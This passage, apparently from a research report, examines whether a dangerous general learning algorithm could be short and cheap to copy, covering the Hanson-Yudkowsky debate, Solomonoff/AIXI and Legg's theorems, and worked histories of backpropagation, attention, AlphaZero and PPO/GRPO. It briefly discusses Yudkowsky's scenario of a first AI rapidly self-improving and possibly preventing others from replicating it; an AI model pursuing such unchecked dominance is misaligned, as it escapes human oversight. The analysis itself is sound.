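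Sourbut thinks the range of plausible designs has narrowed so much that competent engineers know roughly where to look, though he doesn't mean that a finished recipe is in circulation. For example, AI systems have had trouble staying on course through long tasks and learning as they go. He lists six possible remedies, including summarising what has happened so far, keeping notes that the system can search, training on longer tasks, and periodically training the lessons of experience back into the weights, and he thinks some selection of these might be enough. He says that he could see a plausible route to general autonomous AI by 2021, and that some experts saw one by 2017 or earlier. In his view, later advances were predictable in outline, but experiments were needed to find the working details.

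He also argues that even if all the better ideas fail, a few more decades of growth in computing might make it practical to run the short program that imitates evolution in a simulated world. On this argument, the know-how barrier is already low, and the compute barrier is real but temporary.

Sourbut's memory of what he foresaw is weak evidence, since people remember forecasts that came true better than ones that didn't. Finding the working details could also take a lot of compute. Six remedies can be combined in 63 ways, before anyone chooses settings, and the benefits of some combinations may appear only in a large training run. But once one developer has found the combination that works, passing on that knowledge takes almost no compute, because a competitor who hears which one it was can skip the other 62.

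Sourbut allows that the price of compute might also stop falling for most buyers, since a few very rich companies could buy up the best chips or governments could intervene. But his argument is harder to dismiss than Byrnes's because it doesn't require any breakthrough, so his conclusion is unaffected if the cortex turns out to hold no useful secret.

### Minds made of many parts

Marvin Minsky, who remarked that there is no trick, worked out his alternative in the 1970s and 1980s and called it the Society of Mind. It consists of many simple mechanisms, which he called "agents". When a child builds a tower of blocks, one agent finds a block, another picks it up and another puts it down, and none of them is intelligent. In a later reply to reviewers, which *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* quotes, Minsky argued that words such as "intelligence" and "understanding" refer to complex assemblies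 of machinery.

If he was right, somebody who stole the design of one agent would still need hundreds more to build a mind, plus some way of getting them to work together.

Nielsen's position falls between this view and the view that a single simple algorithm is enough. He thinks intelligence will take many simple, powerful ideas, and he likes the answer the mathematician Jack Schwartz gave at a debate about AI in the 1980s, that some of the developments under discussion might be "one hundred Nobel prizes away". Needing many ideas makes the first discovery much slower, but that complexity may not prevent proliferation. If each idea takes ten pages to explain, a hundred of them take a thousand pages, which is still a very small file. Copying is slower only if the ideas are hard to write down or combine.

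### A few insights or thousands

The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that a general AI needs many parts that are hard to combine. He debated this with Yudkowsky in late 2008 on a blog they shared, and the posts were later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). They mainly debated whether a single AI, written by one project, could suddenly go from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1 per cent and Yudkowsky above 10 per cent. The wiki page *Secret sauce for intelligence* quotes Hanson as later saying that their key dispute was about how many insights a general AI needs and how unevenly the gains are divided among them.

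Hanson's best example is Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If a few deep insights were enough to put one group far ahead, Engelbart's team should have been that group, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson doubts that Engelbart would have done much better even if he had traveled through time to see modern software, because useful tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

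Hanson also points out that economists who study innovation find that most of its value comes from many small improvements, and that innovations useful across a wide range of tasks are especially rare. Intelligence covers nearly every mental task. Experienced AI researchers tell him that new designs are mostly rearrangements of old ones. In *Is The City-ularity Near?* he compares a mind to a city. New York is very valuable because of how its parts fit together, but nobody deeply understands why it works. A good city mostly depends on getting many details right, so nobody worries that a genius will discover the theory of cities and build one that outcompetes all the others. Hanson also says that manufacturers often don't know how they achieve their quality, which describes tacit knowledge well.

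Hanson thought that a mind's accumulated content mattered much more than its architecture, the general design that lets it learn. He was following Douglas Lenat, whose program EURISKO had improved some of its own rules in the early 1980s before it stopped making progress. Lenat concluded that programs learn slowly because they know so little. He started Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand until a program knew enough to read and learn for itself. Hanson found this reasonable, and said that if Lenat was right about the importance of knowledge, he would expect serious AI projects to import what Cyc had collected.

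Yudkowsky replied that intelligence is the ability to learn many things, and that knowing many things is only the result. He wrote that a program full of hand-entered facts is "a tape recorder playing back human words". He thought people overestimate knowledge because they can see it but can't see the brain's learning machinery. He also thought architecture was mostly a matter of deep insights, and that a well-designed mind would need less data and computation than a person. He relied heavily on the small biological difference between humans and chimpanzees. Hanson answered that this difference had let humans accumulate culture, a gain that could happen only once.

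Yudkowsky returned to the argument in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* in 2017, after DeepMind had built a new Go program. Earlier versions had used two neural networks and learned partly from expert games. AlphaGo Zero used one network, saw no human games, and was better than any person after three days of playing against itself. Yudkowsky took it as evidence against Hanson that a program could be simpler and stronger without centuries of accumulated Go knowledge. But he also said that if others couldn't simply build their own AlphaGo Zero, it was because Google had special chips, or because DeepMind had experts who could get existing ideas to work, or both. The rival views predict these two barriers.

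Hanson wasn't persuaded. He said that computer science already had plenty of simple tools with superhuman abilities, such as programs for sorting lists, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. People who write broadly useful software combine many such tools, and their main difficulty is usually managing the resulting complexity. He thought the best evidence would be how complex the strongest *broad* systems turned out to be, once they existed.

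Language models are now the strongest general-purpose AI systems, and neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky described them well in advance. They depend on tens of trillions of tokens of mostly human writing, so Hanson was right about the importance of accumulated content. Yet developers didn't enter that content by hand or need Cyc to supply it. A short, general procedure learned it from ordinary text, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected, although he thought a learner would need much less data. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 through a great many small changes rather than a few big ones, which fits Hanson's account of how progress happens. Critics of this reading reply that most of the improvement came from extra compute.

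Even if Yudkowsky is right that a few insights are enough to build a dangerous AI, that wouldn't show that such AI will spread. In his scenario, the first AI improves itself so fast that nobody has time to copy it. Hanson lists factors that affect how unequal competitors are, including designs that depend on a few crucial choices, which widen the gap, and information leaks, which narrow it. If a few insights are enough, the first group's lead will be large but easy to lose, because so little has to leak.

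### Proofs about short learners

Mathematicians have asked how short a very general learner could be if computing power were unlimited. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described a method for predicting the next symbol in any sequence of zeros and ones. It considers every program that would produce the sequence so far and gives a program of length ℓ bits the weight 2^−ℓ, so short programs, which amount to simple explanations, count the most. The probability it assigns to each possible next symbol is proportional to the total weight of the programs that predict that symbol. The method learns quickly. If a 1,000-bit program generates the sequence, the squared errors in the predicted probabilities add up to less than about 350, however long the sequence continues.

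Marcus Hutter extended the method to an agent that also acts, AIXI, which *An Introduction to Induction from an AIT View* (2012) presents as a general reinforcement-learning agent. At step k, with m as the last step it plans for, AIXI chooses the action

a_k = argmax Σ … max Σ (r_k + … + r_m) × Σ_q 2^−ℓ(q).

The last sum adds the weights of all programs q that fit a given history of actions, observations and rewards. AIXI multiplies this sum by the rewards still to come (r_k to r_m) and does the same for every possible future. It then picks the action with the highest total, assuming that it will also choose well at each later step.

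This definition of an ideal learner fits on one line, but no computer can carry it out, because no general procedure can determine whether a program will ever produce the right output. Hutter also defined a version that considers only programs up to l bits long and runs each for t steps, which takes about t × 2^l steps for every action. Even with programs of at most 300 bits, about 37 characters of text, that is more than 10^90 steps, while the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. AIXI therefore supports the premise that a general learner can be short to state, but only by ignoring how much computation it would take to run.

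Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, asked whether there could be a learner as elegant as Solomonoff's that a computer could actually run. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, measures the complexity K of a sequence or a predictor by the length in bits of the shortest program for it. A predictor learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes and is right about every symbol after that. Legg proves that if a predictor p can learn every computable sequence of complexity up to n, then

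K(p) > n − c,

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on n. He also proves that this is nearly the best possible bound, since some predictor with K(p) < n + 1 + 2 log₂(n + 1) + c′, for another constant c′, can do the job.

The first result can be proved by constructing a sequence that a given predictor always gets wrong. A second program runs the predictor and, whenever it predicts a symbol, outputs the other one. This program consists of the predictor plus a few fixed instructions, so it is only slightly longer. If the predictor takes 1,000 bits and the instructions take 100, there is a sequence of complexity at most 1,100 that the predictor can never learn. A predictor that learns every sequence up to complexity n must therefore be about n bits long, even with unlimited time and data.

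Legg concludes from this theorem that very powerful prediction algorithms must be complex. He extends the result to reinforcement learners, because an agent has to predict which actions will bring rewards. But the theorem requires success on *every* sequence up to a given complexity, including one designed to defeat that particular predictor. People don't meet that standard, and an AI could be dangerous without meeting it, so the theorem doesn't prove Minsky and Hanson right.

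A short predictor can learn sequences far more complex than itself. For example, a random string of a million bits that repeats forever has a complexity of about a million bits, but a tiny program that looks for repetition will learn it after processing enough of it, because the complexity is in the data. Language models also get most of their complexity from data.

Legg also proves a result that helps the other side even more. One fixed, short predictor can learn every sequence for which some program reaches the nth symbol in fewer than 2^n steps for all large enough n. The sequences that require a long predictor all take so long to generate that real processes seem unlikely to produce them. However, to make a prediction after n symbols, this short predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each. After 100 symbols, the next prediction would take about 6 × 10^60 steps,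 or around 10^38 years on a fast GPU.

A version of the theorem for learners with limited time is more relevant to real machines. For any practical predictor, there is a sequence it will never learn, and generating that sequence takes about as much compute as running the predictor. Ordinary data is unlikely to contain such a sequence by accident, since generating it means running a copy of the predictor and outputting the opposite of each prediction. An opponent with a copy could generate one deliberately.

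The proofs allow for a short general learner, but the ones they describe are far too slow to use. A practical learner has to save time by making good assumptions about the world, as convolution does for images, and each assumption makes the algorithm a little longer. Byrnes expects a modest number of assumptions to reduce the compute needed to what a gaming card can supply. Proponents of the scaling view think a few assumptions are enough, but that the learner would still need a big computer. Hanson would expect it to need thousands of assumptions. They disagree about how much compute each added page of algorithm can save, which no theorem establishes.

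### Where the predictions differ

The table shows what each view implies for a first dangerous system. Some entries follow from the logic of the view rather than from its supporters' published forecasts.

| | A compact, cheap learner | Compute is the barrier | Know-how is the barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute needed for training | About 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP, within reach of thousands of groups | As much as the largest developers can afford, though the price falls each year | Probably a lot, and not enough without the know-how |
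| First team | Possibly a few people | Anyone who can pay for a huge cluster; the research team could be small | A large organisation, or many specialised firms |
| Time until others replicate it | Weeks or months after they learn the idea | As soon as a rival can raise similar money; years for everyone else | Years, with gradual and partial catching up |
| Value of a stolen idea | Nearly the whole value of the discovery | High for a rival with chips, low for anyone else | Low without the people who know how to use it |

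Sourbut's argument fits the middle column at first, then fits the left column more closely as compute gets cheaper. Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario has a small first team, as in the left column, but perhaps no replication, because the first AI might prevent it.

The bottom row is the easiest to check before anyone builds a dangerous system, because AI companies often lose ideas to competitors. If a small group matched a frontier model on cheap hardware soon after reading a paper, that would be strong evidence for the left column. If well-funded companies with plenty of chips kept failing to use ideas that everyone had read, that would support the know-how view. A rich competitor's quick success would show that know-how is a weak barrier, but not whether a poor competitor could have done the same.

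## How simple past advances were: backpropagation, attention, tree search and reinforcement learning

No theorem settles how short a practical learning algorithm can be, but past advances offer some evidence. Four matter most here: backpropagation, which trains nearly all neural networks; attention, the core of the transformer; the tree search in AlphaZero; and the kind of reinforcement learning that developers now use to improve models' reasoning. All four look simple when written down, but they differ a good deal in how much time, hardware and know-how they needed to become useful.

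### Backpropagation

Training a neural network requires calculating how fast the error would change as each parameter changes. This rate is the parameter's gradient. Backpropagation calculates all the gradients in one sweep, working backwards from the error.

A network with two layers and one parameter in each is enough to show how. The first layer multiplies the input x by w₁ and replaces any negative result with zero. The second layer multiplies the result, h, by w₂. With x = 2, w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 3, h is 1 and the output is 3. If the right answer is 5, the squared error is (3 − 5)² = 4. The gradients then take four steps:

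1. The error changes with the output at a rate of 2 × (3 − 5) = −4.
2. The output changes with w₂ at a rate of h = 1, so the gradient for w₂ is −4 × 1 = −4.
3. The output changes with h at a rate of w₂ = 3, so the error changes with h at a rate of −4 × 3 = −12.
4. h changes with w₁ at a rate of x = 2, so the gradient for w₁ is −12 × 2 = −24.

Both gradients are negative, so increasing either parameter reduces the error. Subtracting a hundredth of each gradient from its parameter raises w₂ to 3.04 and w₁ to 0.74. The output rises to about 4.5, and the error falls from 4 to 0.25.

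Backpropagation is the chain rule, which every calculus student learns, with the steps ordered so that each one reuses earlier results. Without it, a programmer could nudge one parameter at a time and run the network again to see what changed, but for Kimi K3 that would take 2.8 trillion runs for every adjustment. Backpropagation instead works backwards through the network, which takes about as much computation as running it forwards once, according to *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), a history of the field. In Karpathy's *microgpt* file, the backward sweep takes 14 lines.

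People came close to backpropagation long before anyone used it to train a neural network. Control theorists in the 1950s had a method that needed only a slight generalisation to become backpropagation, according to the essay *backstory of backpropagation*. The first explicit and efficient version was apparently in the 1970 master's thesis of a Finnish student, Seppo Linnainmaa, who wanted to estimate rounding errors and didn't mention neural networks. He wrote the thesis in Finnish and never published it. Paul Werbos says he developed the method in 1971, but he had so much trouble publishing it that his application to neural networks appeared only in the early 1980s.

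David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made backpropagation popular with *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986), a four-page paper in *Nature*. They showed that units in the middle of a network came to represent useful features of the task without anyone specifying those features. In a 2018 interview quoted in *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022), Hinton confirmed that many people had invented backpropagation before him. He also recalled that psychologists stayed interested in it after 1986, while in machine learning it lost ground to other methods.

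Banks were using networks trained this way to read cheques in the 1990s, but the method's big success came in 2012. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a network called AlexNet in a competition to label photographs. The right label was missing from its five best guesses 15.3 per cent of the time, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. They had trained its 60 million parameters on 1.2 million labelled images, using two gaming graphics cards for five or six days. They also used newer tricks, such as switching off random parts of the network during training to keep it from memorising the images.

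If its graphics cards ran at about a third of their top speed, training AlexNet took roughly 5 × 10^17 FLOP. The Cray X-MP, one of the fastest computers when the *Nature* paper appeared, could do at most about 800 million operations a second, so it would have needed about 20 years. Nobody had a suitable set of a million labelled photographs either. Backpropagation was short, public and well known for 26 years before it could produce the results it is now famous for.

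This is good evidence for the compute view, but the next learning algorithm may not need better hardware first. Backpropagation became practical only after computers improved, while someone who finds a better algorithm today will have far more powerful computers to run it on from the first day. Once computers were fast enough, three people at a university got backpropagation to work well using two consumer gaming graphics cards.

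### Attention

In a transformer, attention is the only step that moves information from one token to another. The network calculates three lists of numbers for each token, called its query, key and value. Roughly speaking, the query describes the information that would be useful at that point in the text, the key describes what the token has to offer, and the value is the information itself. The whole step is

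Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and d is the length of each key.

Suppose the text so far is three tokens, "Ann", "lost" and "her", and the network is processing "her". Its query is (1, 1, 1, 1). To get a score for each token, the network multiplies the query by that token's key, number by number, adds up the results, and divides by √4 = 2. Softmax turns the scores into weights by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total.

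| Token | Key | Query × key | Divided by 2 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (10, 0) |
| lost | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (0, 10) |
| her | (1, 1, 1, −1) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (5, 5) |

The output for "her" is the weighted average of the three values, about (7.9, 2.1). Most of it comes from "Ann", which makes sense if the model has to determine whom "her" refers to. Training sets the numbers that produce the queries, keys and values, without anyone writing a rule about pronouns.

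Even the division by √d matters. Without it, "Ann" would get a weight of 0.87 instead of 0.67. Real keys are much longer, so the raw scores can be much larger. One token can then get nearly all the weight, which makes the gradients too small to learn from. The need for this division is not obvious from the basic idea of a weighted average, but it can be explained in one sentence.

Attention was introduced in 2014, three years before the transformer made it famous. Translation programs at the time compressed each sentence, whatever its length, into a fixed-length list of numbers, then produced the translation from that list. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) added attention to a recurrent network, the family that includes the LSTM, so that the program could search the original sentence for the relevant parts each time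 it chose a word. The resulting program only matched the best existing system for translating English into French.

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which kept attention but removed the recurrent part of earlier networks. A recurrent network can't process the fiftieth token until it has finished the forty-ninth, however many processors are available. Attention handles all the tokens at once. The disadvantage is that it compares every pair of tokens, so ten times as much text takes a hundred times as much work (*Deep Learning for Physicists*, 2026). For a sentence of 50 tokens in a network 512 numbers wide, an attention layer needs about a tenth of the arithmetic of a recurrent layer. For a document of 100,000 tokens, it needs nearly 200 times as much. The transformer was a good idea partly because the chips available in 2017 could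 do thousands of multiplications at once.

Vaswani and colleagues trained all their models on one machine with eight graphics processors. The smaller of their two main models took 12 hours to train, and the larger took three and a half days. Even the smaller one translated English into German better than every earlier published system, including a combination of several models that had used more than 50 times the compute. So the first version was short and took little compute to train. Within about three years, OpenAI had built GPT-3 on the same design.

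The transformer still took skilled people a lot of work to develop. *Attention Is All You Need* has eight authors. According to a note on its first page, one of them tested "countless model variants" and two others spent "countless long days" on the software. The experiments in the paper alone took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, according to *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025).

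Vaswani and colleagues also report what happened when they changed one part of the smaller model at a time. The unchanged model scored 25.8 on BLEU, which measures a translation's overlap with human ones. Replacing its eight parallel attention calculations with a single one lowered the score by 0.9 points. Leaving out dropout, which switches off random parts of the network and which AlexNet had used in 2012, lowered it by 1.2. Using a different way of marking word order lowered it by only 0.1. Someone who understood attention but forgot dropout would therefore have lost more than someone who used only one attention calculation. None of these changes ruined the model, though, so a competent team could get several details wrong and still see that the idea worked.

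### What 200 lines leave out

Karpathy has written several small programs that show how short the method for training GPTs, the family of transformers behind ChatGPT, is. Willison's *33 posts tagged "andrej-karpathy"* lists minGPT at a few hundred lines and nanoGPT at about 600. Both rely on PyTorch, a large software library that does the calculus and runs the calculations on graphics processors. The later *microgpt* works without such a library and is 200 lines long, or about four printed pages. Attention takes up 16 of those lines.

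The file leaves out almost everything that makes a model useful. Karpathy's list of omissions in the post, which The Daily Compress reproduced, includes nearly all of the training recipe, from filtering trillions of tokens of text to choosing settings that suit the model's size. After the main training, developers train the model again on sample conversations and then with rewards. Karpathy says that none of this changes the core algorithm, but that getting any of the settings wrong at scale can waste millions of dollars.

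He is right that everything else is "just efficiency", but efficiency covers a lot. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, so his one-minute run on a laptop does about 200 million operations, or three million a second. At that rate, training GPT-4 would take around 200 billion years. Some of that gap is easy to close. One reader reported that rewriting the program to handle whole lists of numbers at once made it about 250 times faster. Closing the rest takes expensive chips and specialists in using them.

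Nanochat, which Karpathy released in October 2025, is a better guide to the length of a working system. It covers every stage from preparing the text to a web page where people can talk to the model. Willison (2025), in *nanochat*, puts it at around 8,000 lines, mostly using PyTorch. That would fill roughly 160 printed pages. Willison also reports that four hours of training on eight rented processors costs about $100 and produces a model that can just about hold a conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention custom training pipelines of tens of thousands of lines.

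The whole recipe for a simple chatbot is therefore about 40 times longer than its central idea. It is still short enough for one person to write and for anyone to download in a second. If a dangerous learner were about as long, "a few pages" would be the wrong description of its length, but the practical consequences would be almost the same.

### AlphaZero's tree search

AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi with one algorithm and no human games. It combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. For any position, the network estimates who will win and how promising each move is. The search then uses a simple rule to decide which move to examine next. It picks the move with the highest value of

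Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average result of the positions it has examined after that move, P is the network's first estimate of how promising the move is, n is the number of times it has examined the move, N is the total for all moves, and c is a constant. The second part is a bonus for promising moves that the search has so far neglected.

Suppose c is 1 and the search has examined 100 continuations. Move A has Q = 0.50, P = 0.6 and n = 79, so its total is 0.50 + 0.6 × 10/80 = 0.575. Move B has Q = 0.45, P = 0.3 and n = 19, so its total is 0.45 + 0.3 × 10/20 = 0.60. The search examines B next, although A has the higher average so far. If B keeps scoring poorly, its average and bonus both fall, and the search goes back to A.

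The rest is a loop:

1. Starting from the current position, the program follows the selection rule from move to move until it reaches a position it hasn't examined.
2. The network evaluates that position, and the program adds the result to the averages of all the moves that led there.
3. After 800 rounds of this, the program plays a move, usually one that it has examined often.
4. When the game ends, the program trains the network to predict the winner from each position, and to rate moves in proportion to how often the search examined them.

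The search finds better moves than the network would choose alone, so the network always has better moves to imitate. As the network improves, so does the search. DeepMind published the algorithm as a few hundred lines of simplified Python.

DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and its simpler successors combined deep networks with older ideas. In the 1950s, Arthur Samuel wrote a checkers program that learned by playing against itself. In 1992, Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon used self-play and backpropagation to reach nearly the level of the best human backgammon players. Computer Go programmers adopted Monte Carlo tree search around 2006.

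DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's AI chips to play the training games and far fewer newer ones to train the network. Training took nine hours for chess and 13 days for Go. A single one of those 5,000 chips would have needed about five years to play the same chess games and nearly 180 years to play the Go games. But the trained system played at full strength on a machine with only four of the older chips, so anyone who had the weights would have needed very little hardware to run it.

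AlphaZero also depends on a perfect simulator, which let it play 44 million games of chess against itself. Anyone applying the algorithm outside games would have to find a substitute, and the page that describes AlphaZero doesn't cover that problem.

### Learning from rewards

Reinforcement learning is useful when nobody can supply the right answer but somebody can score an attempt. Most methods for language models are based on the policy gradient, which Williams, one of the authors of the 1986 backpropagation paper, published in 1992. The model tries an action, and training then changes its parameters in proportion to

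A × ∇ log π(a)

where π(a) is the probability that the model gave to action a. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradients, which backpropagation supplies. A is the advantage, meaning how much better the result was than expected. Actions that turned out well become more likely, and actions that turned out badly become less likely.

The estimate is noisy, and a large step based on a few lucky attempts can ruin a model. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2017, limits the steps. If r is the new probability of an action divided by the old one, PPO maximises

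min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where "clip" cuts off any value outside the range, and ε is usually 0.2. Suppose the model gave an action a probability of 10 per cent and it turned out well. Training gains by raising the probability to 12 per cent, but going further adds nothing. If the action turned out badly, the gain stops at 8 per cent. OpenAI used PPO to train a team of programs that beat the world champions at the video game *Dota 2* in 2019, and later to turn language models into helpful assistants.

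PPO usually needs a second network to estimate how good a result to expect, and for a language model that network can be as large as the model itself. In 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek replaced it with simple statistics in a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model answers the same question several times, and each answer's advantage is

A = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

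If four answers earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are 1, −1, −1 and 1. Training makes the two correct answers more likely and the two wrong ones less likely.

In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that it had used GRPO to train a language model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on questions whose answers a program could check, without showing it any worked examples at this stage. The model's score on a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent during training. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, also learned to write much longer chains of reasoning and to go back over its own steps, which nobody had programmed it to do. Its answers were often hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek added more stages of training for the version it released as a product.

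The gains depended heavily on DeepSeek's starting model. If every answer in a group is wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. DeepSeek used groups of 16 answers. A model that solves a problem 15.6 per cent of the time will get at least one right answer in about 93 per cent of such groups, compared with fewer than 2 per cent for a model that solves it once in a thousand attempts.

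Results with weaker models also suggest that this short formula helps most when the model is already strong. When DeepSeek gave a smaller base model, with 32 billion parameters, the same kind of training, it reached only 47 per cent on the competition. The project page for *nanochat* reports that a simplified form of GRPO raised Karpathy's $100 model from 4.6 to 7.6 per cent on primary-school arithmetic problems. However, people without a strong model could download one, since DeepSeek had published the weights of its larger base model.

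### Details missing from the formulas

PPO is also the best-documented case of a short formula that worked as advertised only with many unwritten details. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020), Logan Engstrom, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues compared PPO with TRPO, the more complicated method that PPO had replaced. They noticed that the standard PPO program contained several extras that the original paper barely mentioned or left out, such as rescaling the rewards, gradually reducing the step size and setting the network's starting values in a particular way. They then trained simulated robots to walk and hop using different combinations of method and extras.

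Most of PPO's advantage turned out to come from the extras rather than the clipping formula that gave it its reputation, at least on the tasks tested. With the same extras, TRPO did about as well as PPO, and better on some tasks. Removing the clipping from PPO but keeping the extras hardly made it worse.

*The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* lists what Shengyi Huang and colleagues (2022) had to get right in trying to reproduce PPO's published results exactly. Thirteen of the details apply to nearly every use of PPO, and the rest apply to particular kinds of task, such as Atari games or robot control. Some look trivial, such as a small constant in the optimiser that differs from the usual default.

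GRPO had a similar problem. In 2025 a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University applied plain GRPO to the same 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had used. The team scored 30 per cent on the mathematics competition where DeepSeek had reported 47, and suspected that DeepSeek's paper had left out important details. They reached 50 per cent after making several changes. One of the most useful was to discard groups of answers that were all right or all wrong.

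All this supports the know-how view, but less strongly than one might expect from the number 37. The PPO paper left out the details, but OpenAI had published the program that contained them, so anyone who copied the code got them too. Once Huang and colleagues had written them down, they fitted into a single readable file of a few hundred lines. The need for this kind of know-how hinders people who have only heard the idea but hardly affects those who have the code, and one person can remove the obstacle altogether by publishing a list of the details.

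### Which advances people remember

Choosing backpropagation, attention, tree search and policy gradients as examples makes AI look simpler than it is, because these methods are well known partly for being simple enough to explain in a textbook. An advance made of many small improvements is hard to teach and has no single author to make famous, so people tend to forget it or give the credit to the one part that has a name.

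IBM's Watson beat the two best players of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 by combining more than a hundred techniques for analysing questions and judging possible answers. It was one of the most famous achievements in AI at the time, but hardly anyone studies how it worked now, because it has no central algorithm short enough to fit on a slide. AlphaFold 2, the DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins and led to a Nobel Prize, is also complicated, but people do remember it. The supplement that explains it is about 60 pages long and contains 32 numbered algorithms.

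Today's language models also rely on many innovations besides the famous ones. Barnett catalogued 36 separate innovations used in pretraining, the main stage of training, for two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The transformer is one of the 36. The list leaves out what developers do after pretraining, what closed companies keep secret, and the failed experiments that someone starting from scratch might have to repeat.

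Even the advances that can now be written as short programs were longer at first. Karpathy described *microgpt* as the result of a decade-long obsession with simplifying language models, and it appeared almost nine years after the transformer. He had thought 243 lines was the minimum until he found a way to cut the program to 200, according to *The Illustrated MicroGPT*, a guide to it. Within weeks a reader had posted a 117-line variant. In 2017 the same knowledge was spread across a 15-page paper, a large body of Google's software and the minds of eight people. The length of today's shortest version is therefore a misleading guide to how much a rival would have needed to learn at the time.

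The code got shorter fairly quickly, however. Google released its code along with the paper, and less than a year later the computer scientist Alexander Rush published an annotated version with about 400 lines of code. A long first version of a dangerous algorithm therefore isn't much reassurance against its spread if other people condense it within a year.

The selection problem seriously weakens the claim that AI advances are *usually* short, but it matters much less for the claim that a short one could be dangerous, since one would be enough and important short advances do exist. But backpropagation, attention and the policy gradient are each one component, and a reasoning model needs all three, along with dozens of less famous ones. No past advance has been a complete general learner on its own. Byrnes expects the next one to be, and the history of components can't show whether he is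 right.

### How simple the four advances were

| | First clear statement | First large payoff | Length of a minimal version | What else it needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1970, for rounding errors | 2012, AlexNet | 14 lines | Graphics cards, a million labelled images |
| Attention | 2014, in translation | 2017, the transformer | 16 lines | Chips that work in parallel, large amounts of text |
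| AlphaZero's search | About 2006 for the search; 2017 for the full loop | 2016, AlphaGo | A few hundred lines | A perfect simulator, thousands of chips for training |
| Policy gradients | 1992; PPO in 2017, GRPO in 2024 | 2019, *Dota 2* | One formula; a few hundred lines with the details | Rewards that are easy to check and, for reasoning, a strong base model |

Backpropagation, attention, tree search and reinforcement learning are all easy to state briefly. Even allowing for the bias in which advances people remember, it would not be surprising if the central idea of a more powerful learning algorithm also fitted on a few pages. A complete working version would probably be longer, perhaps closer to nanochat's 8,000 lines of code.

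The advances differed widely in their need for computation. The first striking results with backpropagation and attention needed only a desktop computer or a single server, while AlphaZero needed thousands of chips. An algorithm's length did not predict how much computation it needed. GRPO, the algorithm used to train R1-Zero, has one of the shortest formulas, but R1-Zero started from a base model that had taken nearly 2.8 million processor-hours to train.

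Whether an algorithm is easy to reproduce from a description depends on what the description includes. Skilled teams that had only a paper usually got something working, but it was often clearly worse than the original, as the ByteDance team found with GRPO. Teams that also had the original code could avoid most of this difficulty. A developer that published the idea for a new learning algorithm but not the code might therefore delay others, though the PPO studies give no reason to expect a delay of many years.

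Some of these methods were easy to rediscover, and backpropagation is the clearest case. It is a form of automatic differentiation, a general way for computers to calculate rates of change, which *Differentiable Visual Computing* (2019) calls perhaps one of the most rediscovered ideas in science. A group at University College London also invented a method very similar to AlphaZero's loop, which it published in 2017 for the board game Hex. In both cases the parts were already familiar, and several people had a reason to combine them. Rediscovery is still likely when an idea comes from an unfashionable field, where fewer people might be looking for it. Linnainmaa's thesis was in Finnish and about rounding errors, yet Werbos had the same idea a year later, if his account is right.

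## Whether algorithmic gains depend on large computers

A better algorithm does much more to help dangerous AI spread if small groups save as large a fraction of their compute as the biggest developers do. Several teams have tried to measure how the savings vary with the amount of compute used. Their results appear to conflict, and a statement Anthropic published in December 2026 seems to directly contradict one of the largest studies.

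### The 22,000-fold estimate

For some time the standard estimate of algorithmic gains came from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper fits an equation to results from hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. The equation predicts a model's error from its number of parameters and training tokens, and lets each parameter and token count for more in later years, as they would if algorithms were improving. The fit implied that a developer in 2023 needed about 22,000 times less compute than one in 2012 to reach the same performance.

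This number comes from comparing models that differed in many ways at once, not from training old and new designs side by side. Developers may well use more compute when they think they have a better algorithm, which makes the effects of compute and algorithms hard to separate. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by the economist Parker Whitfill that correcting for this could cut the estimate by a factor of about ten.

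### Taking a transformer apart

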